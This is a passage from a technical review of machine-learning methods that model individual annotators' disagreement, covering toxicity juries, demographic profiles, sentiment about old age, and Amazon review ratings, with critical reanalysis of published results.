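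With so many juries, the verdict is close to an average of the groups' mean ratings, weighted by their seats. A pooled model also learns a weighted average, but its weights depend on who happened to label the data. Suppose one group's predicted ratings average 0.5 and another's average 1.3. With six seats each, the verdict is 0.9 and the comment stays up. With four and eight seats, it is 1.03 and the comment counts as toxic. The system can search for the smallest change in seats that reverses a verdict, which here is moving two seats from the first group to the second.

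Sixteen moderators from communities on Reddit, Discord and similar platforms designed juries for a hypothetical platform. In the original data, 74% of annotators were White. The moderators' juries included, on average, 2.9 times the original share of non-White people and 31.5 times the original share of non-binary people. The juries' verdicts differed from those of a standard classifier on 13.6% of comments. Annotators had disagreed about these comments 46.4% of the time, compared with 37.2% for the rest.

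The moderators' choice of jurors may explain only part of the 13.6%, because the two systems also differ in how well they predict ratings. In a separate test on groups of ten real annotators, whose composition was not changed, jury learning missed the group's average rating by 0.27 and the standard classifier missed it by 0.41. Testing a jury with the same composition as the original data would have separated the two effects.

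### Whether demographic inputs help

Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, used the same toxicity ratings but described each annotator in words. The model's input begins with a short description of the annotator's age, race, gender, education, politics, religion and family, followed by the comment. The input can also include survey answers, such as whether the annotator has seen toxic content and considers it a problem.

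| Information besides the comment | Average error on individual ratings |
|---|---|
| None | 0.88 |
| Identifier | 0.92 |
| Demographics | 0.79 |
| Survey answers | 0.79 |
| Demographics and identifier | 0.85 |
| Demographics and survey answers | 0.69 |
| All three | 0.74 |

Demographics or survey answers alone reduced the error by 10%, and the two together by 22%. Identifiers made predictions worse. An ideal model could ignore an unhelpful identifier, so this result reflects a failure to learn. Fleisig and colleagues suggest that a language model makes poor use of an arbitrary code in its input. Jury learning, which gives each person a trainable embedding, made much better use of individual information from the same dataset.

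The data had no annotator identifiers, so the researchers assigned one to each distinct set of demographic and survey answers. Fewer than 9% of these sets belonged to more than one annotator, so a full profile almost always identifies a single person. Because the researchers split the data by comment, most people in the test set had probably contributed training labels too. The model may have reached its error of 0.69 partly by recognising individuals from their profiles, so the result doesn't show that it would predict equally well for annotators it wasn't trained on.

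A smaller model avoids most of this problem. It used only race, social media use and the annotator's opinion on whether toxic posts are a problem, and its error was 0.79, the same as with full demographics. About 31 annotators on average shared each combination of answers, so the answers could seldom identify an individual. Models with only gender, education or political leaning had errors of 1.0, well above the 0.88 with no annotator information. A useless input shouldn't raise the error that much, so training was evidently unstable, which is a reason for some caution about the 10% gains.

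Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, reached a more negative conclusion using part of the same dataset. They sampled 5,002 annotators, with an average of 22 labels each. They started from the design with a separate output for every annotator and added a layer for each demographic group between the encoder and the outputs. As a control, they trained the same network after shuffling annotators between groups, which keeps the additional parameters but removes their demographic meaning.

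The extra layers did not significantly improve performance for any group. For women, the F1 score was 62.2 without group layers, 62.3 with them and 62.4 with shuffled groups. For men, the scores were 68.0, 67.7 and 67.6. Results for small groups were too noisy to be useful, since only 23 annotators were non-binary.

The title refers to the mistake of inferring how an individual behaves from the average of their group. Suppose members of one group call 60% of borderline comments offensive on average, and members of another call 50% offensive. If individual rates within each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 20 points, there is a 36% chance that a random member of the milder group is stricter than a random member of the other, so the difference between the averages is a poor guide to any one person.

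The studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Fleisig and colleagues compared a model given demographics with one given no information about the annotator, whereas Orlikowski and colleagues added demographics to a model that already learned from each person's own labels. In the earlier partial-pooling example, if demographics explained 5% of the variance between annotators, roughly the average in Saakyan and colleagues' safety datasets, the error would fall by 5% for a person with no labels but by only about 1% for a person with 22 labels.

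The two studies also tested different attributes. Orlikowski and colleagues used gender, age, education and sexual orientation, none of which improved predictions on its own in Fleisig and colleagues' study either. Race was the most useful demographic attribute in that study, but Orlikowski and colleagues' model had no group layer for it. Orlikowski and colleagues also reduced the ratings to toxic or non-toxic, so a group difference of a few tenths of a point often wouldn't change the label.

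Demographics are therefore most likely to help with annotators who have supplied few or no labels, and when the attributes relate to the content. This explains why jury learning could gain from group information when it had no individual information. That gain does not show that the full model needed both kinds of information.

### Clusters, experts and adapters

Later methods are designed to share more between annotators than separate outputs do. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Belay, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) groups annotators by how they label, which requires only anonymous identifiers. For each pair of annotators, the method calculates agreement beyond chance on the items both labelled. It then sorts the annotators into a few clusters, usually three, takes a majority label within each cluster and trains one output per cluster. The final prediction is a vote among the clusters.

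The study covers 40 datasets in 18 languages, but clustering applied only to the 15 datasets in which different annotators had labelled different items. Six of these concern hate speech. The table gives macro-F1 scores, which average the F1 scores of all the classes, for models with a shared encoder.

| Language | Annotators | Output for each annotator | Output for each cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
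| Amharic | 11 | 71.5 | 72.5 |
| English | 18 | 71.9 | 73.6 |
| Igbo | 6 | 88.2 | 84.0 |
| Oromo | 9 | 61.9 | 71.9 |
| Somali | 7 | 61.9 | 59.4 |
| Tigrinya | 8 | 73.3 | 71.1 |
| Average | | 71.5 | 72.1 |

Clustering helped in three of the six languages and made little difference on average. It was more useful for models without a shared encoder, where the average rose from 62.3 to 70.4, because a cluster provides more training labels than a single annotator. The argument about computation also applies mainly to those models, since adding 18 output layers to a shared encoder had lengthened training on the Gab posts by less than two minutes.

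Belay and colleagues also report large gains over training on majority votes, but some of their baselines had learned almost nothing. On the English data, their majority-vote model scored 47.4, while labeling every post non-hateful would score about 47.5. These are the same Gab posts used by Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues, whose majority-vote model found more than two-thirds of the hateful ones. Belay and colleagues' scores also measure agreement with majority labels, so we can't tell from them whether the clusters preserve minority views.

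*Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* uses both individual and demographic information about annotators. Its model, DEM-MoE, contains several small networks called experts. For each rating, a gate takes the comment, an annotator embedding and demographic embeddings as input, selects two or three experts, and combines their outputs. The model can therefore use the same expert for people with similar backgrounds on one kind of comment and different experts on another.

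On the toxicity ratings that jury learning used, DEM-MoE had lower error than all the models it was compared with, including jury learning, in every demographic group. Jury learning takes the same kinds of input, so the improvement over it comes from the architecture, not additional information. Only 40% of annotators overlapped between training and test, so the result also fits the idea that demographics help most with unfamiliar people. DEM-MoE did worse on the DICES-350 safety ratings, where demographics predict little and a fine-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters was best. Training adjusted 3.4 million parameters for the Llama model and 2.5 million for DEM-MoE.

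Separate outputs and clusters leave the encoder the same for everyone. Ignatev, Paperno and Poesio (2025), in *Hypernetworks for Perspectivist Adaptation*, instead change how the encoder itself processes a text for each annotator. They use adapters, small corrections to the weights of a frozen language model. If W is one of the model's weight matrices, the version for annotator i is

$$W_i = W+B_iA_i$$

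where $B_i$ has two columns and $A_i$ has two rows. For a matrix of 768 by 768, this correction takes 3,072 numbers instead of 589,824. Storing separate corrections for every annotator and layer would still add up, so a second network, the hypernetwork, generates them from the annotator's identifier and the layer's number. Training adjusts only the hypernetwork.

Ignatev and colleagues tested the method on four datasets about offensiveness, hate speech and irony, with 6 to 819 annotators. It performed about as well as two methods based on annotator embeddings while training considerably fewer parameters, but it was sensitive to its settings. On the irony data, the chosen settings reached an F1 score of about 68.5, but a higher learning rate or weaker regularisation often left the score near 50 because the model learned to predict only the most common label. The method also needs an identifier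 from the training data, so in this form it can't predict for a new user.

### Whose predicted label should decide

A platform that hides a comment only from readers who would find it offensive can use each reader's own predicted label. But removing the comment affects all readers, so somebody has to decide how to weigh their opinions, even if the model predicts every opinion perfectly.

Following the majority is one such choice, and *The Consensus Trap* (2026) argues that it typically reproduces a Western, White and male perspective and overrides the experience of marginalised groups. The strength of this objection depends on who labelled the data and whether the groups disagree about the comment. A majority of a platform's own users would also have a better claim to decide than a majority of whichever crowd workers were available.

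Fleisig and colleagues give special weight to the group that a comment targets, because its members bear the harm and are likely to know the context. A second model predicts the target from the text, and the system then predicts the ratings of annotators from that group. This reduced the error on the group's average rating from 0.76 to 0.59. But in a check of 100 comments, the predicted list of target groups was exactly right for only 58%, so the system would sometimes predict the ratings of the wrong annotators. The rule also doesn't clearly specify whose ratings should count when a comment sets two groups against each other, or when members of the targeted group disagree.

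In jury learning, whoever assigns the seats could include people with relevant experience or deliberately exclude them, and the software would produce a verdict either way. Gordon and colleagues therefore recommend that platforms publish the composition of their juries, and warn that a platform might use a jury to avoid blame for its own policy.

Sending contested comments to human moderators doesn't avoid the problem, because moderators have different standards too. A 2021 paper by Gordon and colleagues cites a study of one popular Reddit forum, where moderators disagreed on 29% of the removed posts.

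## Sentiment about old age: one dataset, three studies

The studies of offensive language left open whether a demographic profile gives a model information about how a person judges texts or merely identifies the person. A dataset of sentiment ratings helps to distinguish these possibilities. Three studies have trained models on it, and their results seem to conflict. One found profiles almost useless for predicting new annotators' ratings, while another found that they raise accuracy from 49.1% to 90.5%.

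### The dataset

*Addressing Age-Related Bias in Sentiment Analysis* (Díaz, Johnson and colleagues, 2018) studied how language models handle discourse on ageing. In its dataset, 1,481 people in the United States gave 60,654 labels to 14,071 short texts, using a five-point scale from "very negative" to "very positive". One text is "Old people's appearance contains so much lived life". Most of the others are tweets, and a small test set comes from age-related blog posts.

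Each person labelled about 41 texts, and most texts have four or five labels. The annotators also gave details about themselves, including their age, income, politics and the region where they live. The dataset's creators told Deng, Zhang and colleagues (*You Are What You Annotate*, 2023) that the quality checks removed people who finished in less than half the median time and looked for people who gave the same answer throughout.

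Only 892 texts, about 6%, received the same label from everyone. About 6,700 received two different labels, 5,700 received three, and 819 received four or five. A pooled model gives each text a single answer, so if a text has u different labels, that answer must be wrong for at least u − 1 of them. Over all texts, this adds up to about 20,600 unavoidable errors, or 34% of the labels, so even a pooled model that had memorised the whole dataset could match at most 66% of the labels.

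### A learned vector for each annotator

Deng and colleagues gave BERT two kinds of information about the annotator. The first is an annotator embedding $e_a$, as in jury learning. The second is an annotation embedding, which summarises the person's other labels. Each of the five labels y has a learned vector $v_y$. When the model trains on text k from annotator a, the annotation embedding is the average

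$$n_{a,k} = \frac{1}{|K_a|-1}\sum_{j \in K_a,\ j \neq k} v_{y_j}$$

where $K_a$ is the set of training texts that a labelled and $y_j$ is a's label for text j. Leaving out text k keeps the answer itself out of the average. At test time, the average covers all of the annotator's training labels.

Suppose that an annotator's 40 other labels are 20 "neutral", 10 "somewhat positive" and 10 "somewhat negative". The annotation embedding is then

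$$0.5\,v_{\text{neutral}}+0.25\,v_{\text{somewhat positive}}+0.25\,v_{\text{somewhat negative}}$$

The annotation embedding depends only on how often a person uses each label, so two annotators with the same frequencies get the same vector even if they disagree about every text they share. The annotator embedding doesn't have this restriction, but the model must learn it from the person's labels alone.

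Two weights determine how strongly the embeddings count for a particular text. If s is the average of the text's word vectors, the weights are

$$\alpha_a = (W_s s)\cdot(W_a e_a), \qquad \alpha_n = (W_s s)\cdot(W_n n_a)$$

where the W's are learned matrices. BERT puts a marker at the start of every text and bases its classification on the marker's final vector. Deng and colleagues replace the marker's initial vector c with

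$$c+\alpha_a e_a+\alpha_n n_a$$

and leave the rest of the network as it is. For this dataset, the additions amount to about 1% of BERT's parameters.

They tested the method in two ways. With seen annotators, the test texts are new, but every annotator in the test set also contributed training labels. With unseen annotators, 70% of the annotators are in the training set and the other 30% in the test set. The table gives the accuracy of BERT-base, the smaller of two BERT models, on individual labels.

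| Task | Seen, text only | Seen, both embeddings | Unseen, text only | Unseen, both embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment about old age | 47.1% | 64.6% | 43.9% | 37.9% |
| Emotions in Reddit comments | 63.0% | 69.9% | 62.9% | 62.0% |
| Offensive tweets | 75.1% | 75.8% | 74.9% | 74.2% |
| Which of two texts is funnier | 54.3% | 53.9% | 54.3% | 53.5% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 40.8% | 44.4% | 40.8% | 40.3% |

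The gain for seen annotators is by far the largest on the sentiment data. One reason is that its annotators have very different labeling habits. Always predicting the most common label in the dataset is right 37.5% of the time. Always predicting each annotator's own most common label is right 49.5% of the time, which beats BERT's 47.1% even though it ignores the text. Larger language models hardly helped. Without annotator information, six models from three families scored between 45.8% and 48.8%.

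For unseen annotators, the embeddings did not help on any of the five tasks, and they made performance on sentiment considerably worse. A new annotator has no trained embedding and no past labels to average. The model never learned to rely on the text alone, because it always had useful embeddings during training. Hiding the embeddings for some training examples might reduce the harm, but it could not make them improve predictions for new annotators.

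Deng and colleagues also sorted the annotation embeddings into five clusters and found that different demographic features were prevalent in each. They conclude that the embeddings can be grounded in demographics. The clusters are weak evidence for this, because the embeddings encode only each annotator's label frequencies. With five labels and five clusters, the clusters may group people by the label they use most, and some demographic differences between clusters would arise by chance.

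### Profiles that work as identifiers

In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski and colleagues tested demographics directly by fine-tuning the language model Llama 3 8B on five datasets with a total of 147,297 labels. The tasks were to rate the intimacy of tweets, the offensiveness of Reddit comments, the politeness of emails, the safety of chatbot conversations (from DICES-350) and the sentiment of the texts about old age.

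The model received the text alone, with the annotator's demographics (age, gender, race and education), with a number identifying the annotator, or with both. The researchers trained each version 30 times from different random starting points, which makes even small differences detectable. They scored the versions by macro-F1.

For annotators who appeared in the training data, demographics improved predictions on all five tasks. Identifiers improved them much more, and adding demographics to an identifier made no substantial difference. For annotators who did not appear in the training data, no version did appreciably better than the text alone. This is expected for identifiers, since a new identifier carries no information the model could have learned to use. The result for demographics is more surprising, because a model that had learned how older women rate texts, for example, should be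 able to apply this to older women who weren't in the training data.

For sentiment, the test on unseen annotators was fairly easy. The 297 new annotators labelled 9,017 texts, most of which were also in the training data with other people's labels. The model therefore had a good chance to learn what was contentious about each text, and needed the profile only to predict which side a new person would take.

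To explain the conflicting results, Orlikowski and colleagues divided the seen annotators by how common their profiles were. Demographics helped most for people whose combination of the four attributes was unique in the test set, and gave no consistent or substantial gain for people with the most common profiles. A unique profile works as an identifier, so the model can learn that person's habits from their training labels without learning anything about the group.

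The sentiment data fit this explanation less neatly. The most common profile, White women in their fifties with some college education, covers 86 people, which is more than the number of people with unique profiles. Fewer than 6% of the annotators therefore have a unique profile, too few to account for a large gain on the whole dataset. Profiles shared by only two or three people may also help, since the group's average habits are still a fair guide to each member.

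Orlikowski and colleagues mention another interpretation, that people with rare profiles may have had experiences that affect their judgments more strongly. The test on unseen annotators can't rule this out, because a model can't learn the effect of a profile that is absent from its training data. But if the effect is specific to each profile, it is no more useful than an identifier for predicting how new people will label.

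Identifiers also helped the model represent disagreement. The researchers compared the distribution of predicted labels for each text with the distribution of the annotators' labels, and found that identifiers improved the match most on texts that divided the annotators. On every task except offensiveness, the model with identifiers matched the distributions for these texts almost as well as those for texts on which annotators mostly agreed.

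Two earlier studies that put an identifier into the text got the opposite result. In Deng and colleagues' study, adding one lowered BERT's accuracy on sentiment from 47.1% to 39.2%, and Fleisig and colleagues' toxicity model also did worse with one. The difference may come from training, since Orlikowski and colleagues chose the learning rate separately for each form of input, whereas Deng and colleagues used a single rate throughout. Model size may also matter, as Llama 3 is much larger than the models in the other two studies.

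### From 49.1% to 90.5%

Zhu and colleagues put a longer profile of twelve fields into BERT's input: age, race, Hispanic or Latino origin, where the person grew up, where they live now, region, income, education, employment, living situation, politics and gender. The input begins with an instruction to work out how positive or negative the annotator judged the sentence, followed by the sentence and the profile, which is written out in words.

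| Method | Annotator information | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | None | 49.1% |
| D3G, which weights the outputs of several classifiers | Profile | 54.2% |
| Deng and colleagues' embeddings | Identity and past labels | 64.6% |
| Annotator-informed training | Profile | 90.5% |

Chance can't explain such differences. With 1,419 test labels, an accuracy of 90.5% has a standard error of about 0.8 points, and three training runs gave nearly the same result.

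Zhu and colleagues also tried a simpler design. One fixed network turns the sentence into a vector h(x), another turns the profile into a vector g(m), and they train only a small classifier on top. The results depend almost entirely on the type of classifier.

| Network for the sentence | Classifier | Sentence only | With profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | Linear | 45.85% | 46.42% |
| DistilBERT | Small neural network | 55.07% | 78.45% |
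| Multilingual BERT | Linear | 43.06% | 43.94% |
| Multilingual BERT | Small neural network | 53.90% | 83.41% |

A linear classifier gives each label y the score

$$w_y \cdot h(x)+u_y \cdot g(m)+b_y$$

and picks the label with the highest score. The profile contributes the same amount to a label's score whatever the sentence is. The classifier can therefore learn that retired people choose "very positive" more often than others, but not that they do so only for sentences about grandchildren. A neural network can learn such combinations. It can also learn that one particular set of twelve answers belongs to somebody who nearly always chooses "neutral".

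### Reconciling the three studies

Zhu and colleagues set out to predict labels from new annotators, but this experiment doesn't test that, because the training set includes labels from every test annotator. They describe 59,235 training sentences from 1,481 annotators and 1,419 test sentences from 878 annotators. The dataset has only 1,481 annotators in all, so the 878 must also be in the training set. The "sentences" must be labels, since the two counts add up to 60,654, the number of labels in the dataset, which has only 14,071 texts.

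The split also appears to be the one Deng and colleagues used for seen annotators, which they report in rounded figures as 59,000 and 1,400 labels. Naihao Deng is an author of both papers. MichiganNLP, the research group that published the benchmark files, says it kept the same annotators in training and test by removing test labels from anyone missing from the training set.

The 90.5% doesn't contradict the finding that demographics fail to help with unseen annotators, because it concerns annotators whose labels the model had trained on. Zhu and colleagues don't test whether the model used the profile to learn about groups or to recognise individuals, but there is good reason to suspect that it recognised individuals.

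Part of the evidence is that the linear classifiers gained less than one point from the annotators' profiles. Predicting each annotator's own most common label gives 49.5% accuracy, which shows that people differ strongly in which labels they prefer. If these preferences followed age, politics or income in any simple way, a linear classifier would learn them from the profile. Demographics might matter only in combination with each other or with particular sentences, but it would be odd for such effects to add more than 20 points when the simple ones add almost nothing. Recognising individuals would produce this pattern, because a linear classifier has too few weights to adjust for each of 1,481 people separately, while a neural network is more flexible.

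Twelve fields also identify people far better than four. The most common four-field profile belongs to 86 women. If two of them chosen at random had a 40% chance of giving the same answer to each of seven further questions, independently, the chance of matching on all seven would be $0.4^7$, or about 0.0016. Each woman would then have an 87% chance of being unique among the 86. With a 50% chance of a match on each question, this falls to 51%. The real figure is uncertain because some answers, such as those about income and employment, are related. But most people in the dataset belong to smaller groups, so a full profile probably identifies the majority of them.

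### Why the result is still puzzling

The profile beat Deng and colleagues' embeddings by 26 points on what seems to be the same split, although a profile that serves only as an identifier should do no better than a learned identifier. By the ordering of the three Bayes risks, an ideal model would gain nothing from replacing an annotator's identity with their profile, so the advantage must come from how the models learned or from something in the data that has little to do with annotators' opinions.

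Differences in training could account for some of it. Deng and colleagues trained for three passes through the data at a learning rate of 0.00001, while Zhu and colleagues trained for ten passes at five times that rate. Embeddings learned from scratch, with about 40 labels each, may need the longer training. The profile also enters the network as words, which every layer can compare with the words of the sentence, whereas the embeddings only change the vector of one marker. But that comparison can't be essential, since small neural networks reached 78% and 83% with two fixed vectors.

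The level of accuracy is harder to explain than the gap, because annotators' own inconsistency limits any model's accuracy. If an annotator's most likely label for a text has probability p, two independent answers from that annotator match with probability at least p². For a model to average 0.905, annotators must therefore repeat their own answers at least 0.905² = 82% of the time. In the test by Abercrombie and colleagues, people repeated their sentiment labels only 69% of the time, which would limit any model to about 83% accuracy. That test used unusually contentious items and different annotators, so the comparison isn't conclusive. But the texts about old age are contentious too, and annotators disagreed on 94% of them.

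The model would also have to predict how each person would rate a sentence from a blog, based on about 40 labels that person gave to tweets. Forty labels are enough to learn which label someone uses most and perhaps how strict they generally are, but probably not enough to predict nine out of ten new answers correctly on a five-point scale.

It is therefore worth ruling out accidental clues to the label. For example, if some people rated the same text twice, with one answer in the training set and the other in the test set, a model that recognises people and trains for long enough could memorise the answer. Differences in how the profile fields were recorded might also track the labels. Nothing in the published results shows that either occurred. Searching the two sets for repeated pairs of person and text would be a quick first check.

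The decisive experiment would split the data by annotator, as in the other two studies, but keep the twelve-field profile. If accuracy on new annotators falls to about 49%, the profile was working as an identifier. If accuracy stays well above that, the eight fields that Orlikowski and colleagues left out contain information about how people judge these texts. A second experiment would keep the original split but give each annotator someone else's profile, the same one in training and test. The profile would still identify the annotator but no longer describe their demographics, so unchanged accuracy would show that the demographic information was irrelevant.

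Neither experiment needs new labels. Zhu and colleagues' paper links to no code, but it gives the prompt, the number of passes and the learning rate, and the dataset is public. Until someone runs the experiments, the 90.5% is evidence that annotator information can help a lot in predicting labels from people who have already supplied some, but not that a profile predicts a new annotator's opinions.

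### Imitating annotators from a description

All these models learned from thousands of labels. A language model that had already learned how different kinds of people judge texts could imitate an annotator from a description in its prompt, without those labels. As a baseline, Orlikowski and colleagues gave Llama 3 an annotator's demographics and asked for that person's rating, without fine-tuning the model. On most tasks the predictions were worse than those of a fine-tuned model that saw only the text, and adding demographics to the prompt sometimes helped and sometimes hurt.

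Four demographic attributes may be too thin a description. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) used much richer ones, having language models imitate individual experts based on the experts' profiles, writing and doctoral dissertations, but the resulting labels still varied little. Models from different companies disagreed with each other far more. This disagreement helped the study find difficult items, since accuracy fell as disagreement grew. But two companies' models may not differ in the same ways that two experts do.

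Examples of a person's labels are another way to describe that person. Chochlakis, Potamianos and colleagues (2024), in *Aggregation Artifacts in Subjective Tasks Collapse Large Language Models' Posteriors*, put 45 labelled texts into the prompts of six language models and asked them to label new ones for emotions or moral themes. The texts and their order stayed the same, while the labels came either from one annotator or from a majority-based combination of all annotators. The models usually predicted the combined labels less well than individual ones. When ranked with individual annotators by how well the models predicted their labels, the combined labels were at the 22nd percentile on average.

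The researchers give the same explanation that Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues gave for hate speech, that majority labels don't follow any one standard. The evidence here comes from only eleven annotators and doesn't show that the models adapted much to each person. The models did best with annotators whose labels resembled the predictions they made when the labels in the prompt were shuffled and so contained no information about the texts. They often predicted the labels of people with unusual views better than those of people close to the majority, but this trend was statistically significant in only six of 24 comparisons.

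Inconsistent majority labels also explain only part of the models' difficulties. With combined labels, all six did clearly worse than a much smaller BERT-based model trained on the task. The six models date from 2023 and 2024, and later models may use examples better.

### Imitating annotators by reasoning

A model that reasons before it answers could consider how different people might read a text. Two studies tested this by having models predict how the labels divide among all annotators, which is easier than imitating individuals. That distribution of labels is the average posterior that a pooled model learns.

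Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, compared ordinary chat models with reasoning models built on the same base. The reasoning models were trained with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Each model was given the original annotation guidelines and estimated, for example, what share of people would call a post hateful. The researchers tested 60 combinations of model size, type of reasoning and prompting method on hate speech, emotions and preferences between chatbot answers.

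On texts that strongly divided people, the reasoning models came closer to the true share than the chat models in only 18% of comparisons. Making the reasoning models reason for longer rarely helped, but prompting the chat models to reason step by step helped in 70% of comparisons. In a sample of 40 texts, the researchers found that the reasoning models usually focused on the guidelines and treated them as if everyone would apply them the same way, while the chat models took more account of people's different backgrounds.

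The test on divided texts favours models that hedge. The minority share was always between a third and a half, so a model that answered "50%" every time would never be wrong by more than 17 points. The best average errors of the prompted models, over all sizes and types of reasoning, ranged from 16 to 18 points across the five datasets, so none was clearly better than this constant answer. On randomly chosen texts, where most people agree, the reasoning models were more accurate than the chat models in 62% of comparisons. Their weakness is thus limited to overconfidence about divided texts.

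On random samples from four of the five datasets, DeBERTa, a small model fine-tuned on thousands of human labels, predicted the shares more accurately than any of the prompted models. The exception was the dataset of preferences between chatbot answers.

In *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Chen, Hull and colleagues (2026) studied which part of a model's prediction its reasoning controls. They used items with about 100 human labels each. For some items, people judged whether one sentence follows from another, and for others, which of two explanations is more plausible. Seven reasoning models answered the items first with their own reasoning, then with another model's reasoning in its place.

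Differences between the reasoning texts accounted for about 99% of the variation in the accuracy of the final answer, and it hardly mattered which model read them. But the model that read the reasoning accounted for 68% to 83% of the variation in how far the probabilities over the possible answers were from the human distribution, while the reasoning accounted for only 9% to 22%.

Chen and colleagues conclude that reasoning determines the top answer but does little to calibrate the rest of the distribution. Their results suggest a somewhat milder conclusion, since reasoning brought nearly every model's distribution closer to the human one. If all the reasoning texts improve the distribution by a similar amount, the improvement won't appear as variation between them. The small percentages therefore mean that it matters little whose reasoning a model is given, and reasoning can still be useful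 in general.

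## Product reviews: adapting to a reviewer never seen before

Demographic profiles did not help models predict how new annotators would rate sentiment, and a new annotator has no past labels for a model to learn from. But the person may have written other text that a model could use. On a shopping site, for example, the model could read a customer's other reviews, without their star ratings, before predicting the rating of the latest one.

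### Unlabelled inputs as annotator information

The idea comes from medicine. A flow cytometer measures several properties of every cell in a blood sample, and a pathologist then marks which cells are lymphocytes, a type of white blood cell. The measurements vary between patients, so the pathologist plots all of a patient's cells and draws the boundary to fit. Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2011), in *Generalizing from Several Related Classification Tasks to a New Unlabeled Sample*, built a classifier that works similarly. It receives a cell x together with P, the distribution of all the patient's unlabelled cells, and takes the sign of

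$$f(P,x)=\sum_i\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,y_{ij}\,k_P(P_i,P)\,k_X(x_{ij},x)$$

Here $y_{ij}$ is +1 or −1, the label of cell j from training patient i, and $\alpha_{ij}$ is a learned weight. The function $k_X$ measures how similar two cells are, and $k_P$ measures how similar two patients' distributions are. A training cell therefore has more influence if it resembles the new cell and comes from a similar patient. Setting $k_P$ to 1 for every pair of patients makes the method equivalent to pooled training.

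In a test with ten training patients and 25 new ones, the method's error was 2.29%, compared with 2.32% for pooled training. The difference is three cells in 10,000, so the experiment shows that the method works but gives little evidence that it improves on pooled training.

The method can match a classifier that knows the patient's exact posterior if the distribution of inputs determines the posterior:

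$$P(Y \mid X, D=d) = F\big(P(X \mid D=d)\big)$$

for some fixed rule F. With M as the distribution of inputs, R_DI then equals R_full. A later version of the work, Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning*, points out that this differs from covariate shift because the posterior can vary too.

The condition is plausible for blood cells, because the pathologist draws the boundary by looking only at the unlabelled plot. For reviews, it means that how people rate can be inferred from how they write, which may be only partly true. A customer who complains a lot could be a strict judge or could have bought several bad products. The idea does not help with data such as the chatbot safety ratings, where every annotator judged the same conversations, so the inputs contain no information about who was judging.

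### The Amazon reviews task

The benchmark collection *WILDS* includes a task in which a model reads an Amazon review and predicts its rating, from one to five stars. The training set has 245,502 reviews by 1,252 people. The test set has 100,050 reviews by 1,334 other people, 75 each. Reviews by a third group of people are used to choose settings.

The main score is the accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile, so only a tenth of reviewers get worse predictions. Pooled training of DistilBERT, a small language model, gave an average accuracy of 71.9% but only 53.8% at the 10th percentile. Accuracy for individual reviewers ranged from 12% to 100%. If the model were equally accurate for everyone, chance alone would put the 10th percentile at 65.4%, so some reviewers are harder to predict than others. CORAL, IRM and GroupDRO did no better than pooled training, and neither did giving rare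 star ratings more weight.

The pooled model was also more accurate, at 74.7%, on new reviews by people in the training set, although it never received their names. *WILDS* assigned reviewers to the two sets at random, so both sets of reviews should be about equally difficult. The model had probably learned some reviewers' favourite phrases and the ratings that go with them.

### Adding twenty other reviews

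Zhu and colleagues used this task to test annotator-informed training, with a reviewer's other texts as M. They fine-tuned a language model that accepts long inputs, giving it the current review followed by 20 randomly chosen reviews by the same person, without their star ratings. The input limit was 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words), or about 97 for each of the 21 reviews, so the model may not have seen all 20 additional reviews when the reviewer wrote long ones.

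The table gives the average of three training runs and the spread between them. D3G is a different way of using the same information.

| Method | Average accuracy | 10th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 72.2% ± 1.1 | 55.1% ± 0.8 |
| D3G | 71.8% ± 0.1 | 54.7% ± 0.0 |
| Annotator-informed training | 73.4% ± 0.1 | 56.4% ± 0.8 |

The gain in average accuracy is 1.2 points, about the same as the spread between the pooled runs. If the spreads are standard deviations, two equally good methods would differ this much about one time in five. The gain at the 10th percentile is 1.3 points, which equals one more correct review out of 75 and would occur by chance about one time in ten. More runs would show whether the improvement is real.

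The informed model also beat the best earlier result that Zhu and colleagues list, 54.7% at the 10th percentile. But that result came from DistilBERT, and pooled training of the newer language model already reached 55.1%.

A variant that takes less compute gives better evidence of a gain. It leaves the language model fixed, turns each review into a vector, and averages the vectors of all the person's reviews. A small classifier then receives the current review's vector along with that average.

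| Language model | Classifier | Average accuracy without and with other reviews | 10th percentile without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | Linear | 67.4% → 68.2% | 48.0% → 48.0% |
| DistilBERT | Small neural network | 67.6% → 68.3% | 48.0% → 49.3% |
| Multilingual BERT | Linear | 72.1% → 73.2% | 53.3% → 54.7% |
| Multilingual BERT | Small neural network | 73.0% → 73.2% | 53.3% → 55.1% |

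Average accuracy rose by 0.2 to 1.1 points in all four comparisons. The comparisons share the same test reviewers, so they are weaker evidence than four independent tests, but they make it more likely that the other reviews contain some useful information.

The linear classifiers gained at least as much as the neural networks. Linear classifiers can only shift all of a reviewer's predictions towards certain ratings, so most of the benefit may come from estimating how generous the reviewer is. In the sentiment data, neural networks gained more from the profiles than linear classifiers did, probably because they used the profiles to recognise individuals. That is impossible here because every test reviewer is new.

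Zhu and colleagues also tried learning what to average. If $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are the vectors of a person's reviews, this version computes

$$\rho\!\left(\frac{\phi(x_1)+\dots+\phi(x_n)}{n}\right)$$

where φ and ρ are small neural networks trained for the task. It did no better than the plain average, with accuracies of 68.2% and 73.2% for the two language models.

### Borrowing the outputs of similar reviewers

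D3G, the method of Yao, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Domain Generalization with Domain Relations*, starts from the design with a shared network and a separate output for each source of data. A new source t has no output of its own, so D3G combines the existing ones:

$$\hat y=\frac{\sum_d a_{dt}\,f^{(d)}(x)}{\sum_d a_{dt}}$$

where $f^{(d)}$ is the output for training source d and $a_{dt}$ is its similarity to the new source. The similarity mixes a fixed measure, such as the distance between two countries, with one that a neural network learns from descriptions of the sources. During training, D3G also practises predicting each source's labels from the outputs of the others.

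The method assumes that sources with similar descriptions label inputs similarly. Yao and colleagues prove that, under this assumption, the excess loss on a new source is at most about

$$B+\sqrt{\frac{C}{n\,N\,B^{r}}}$$

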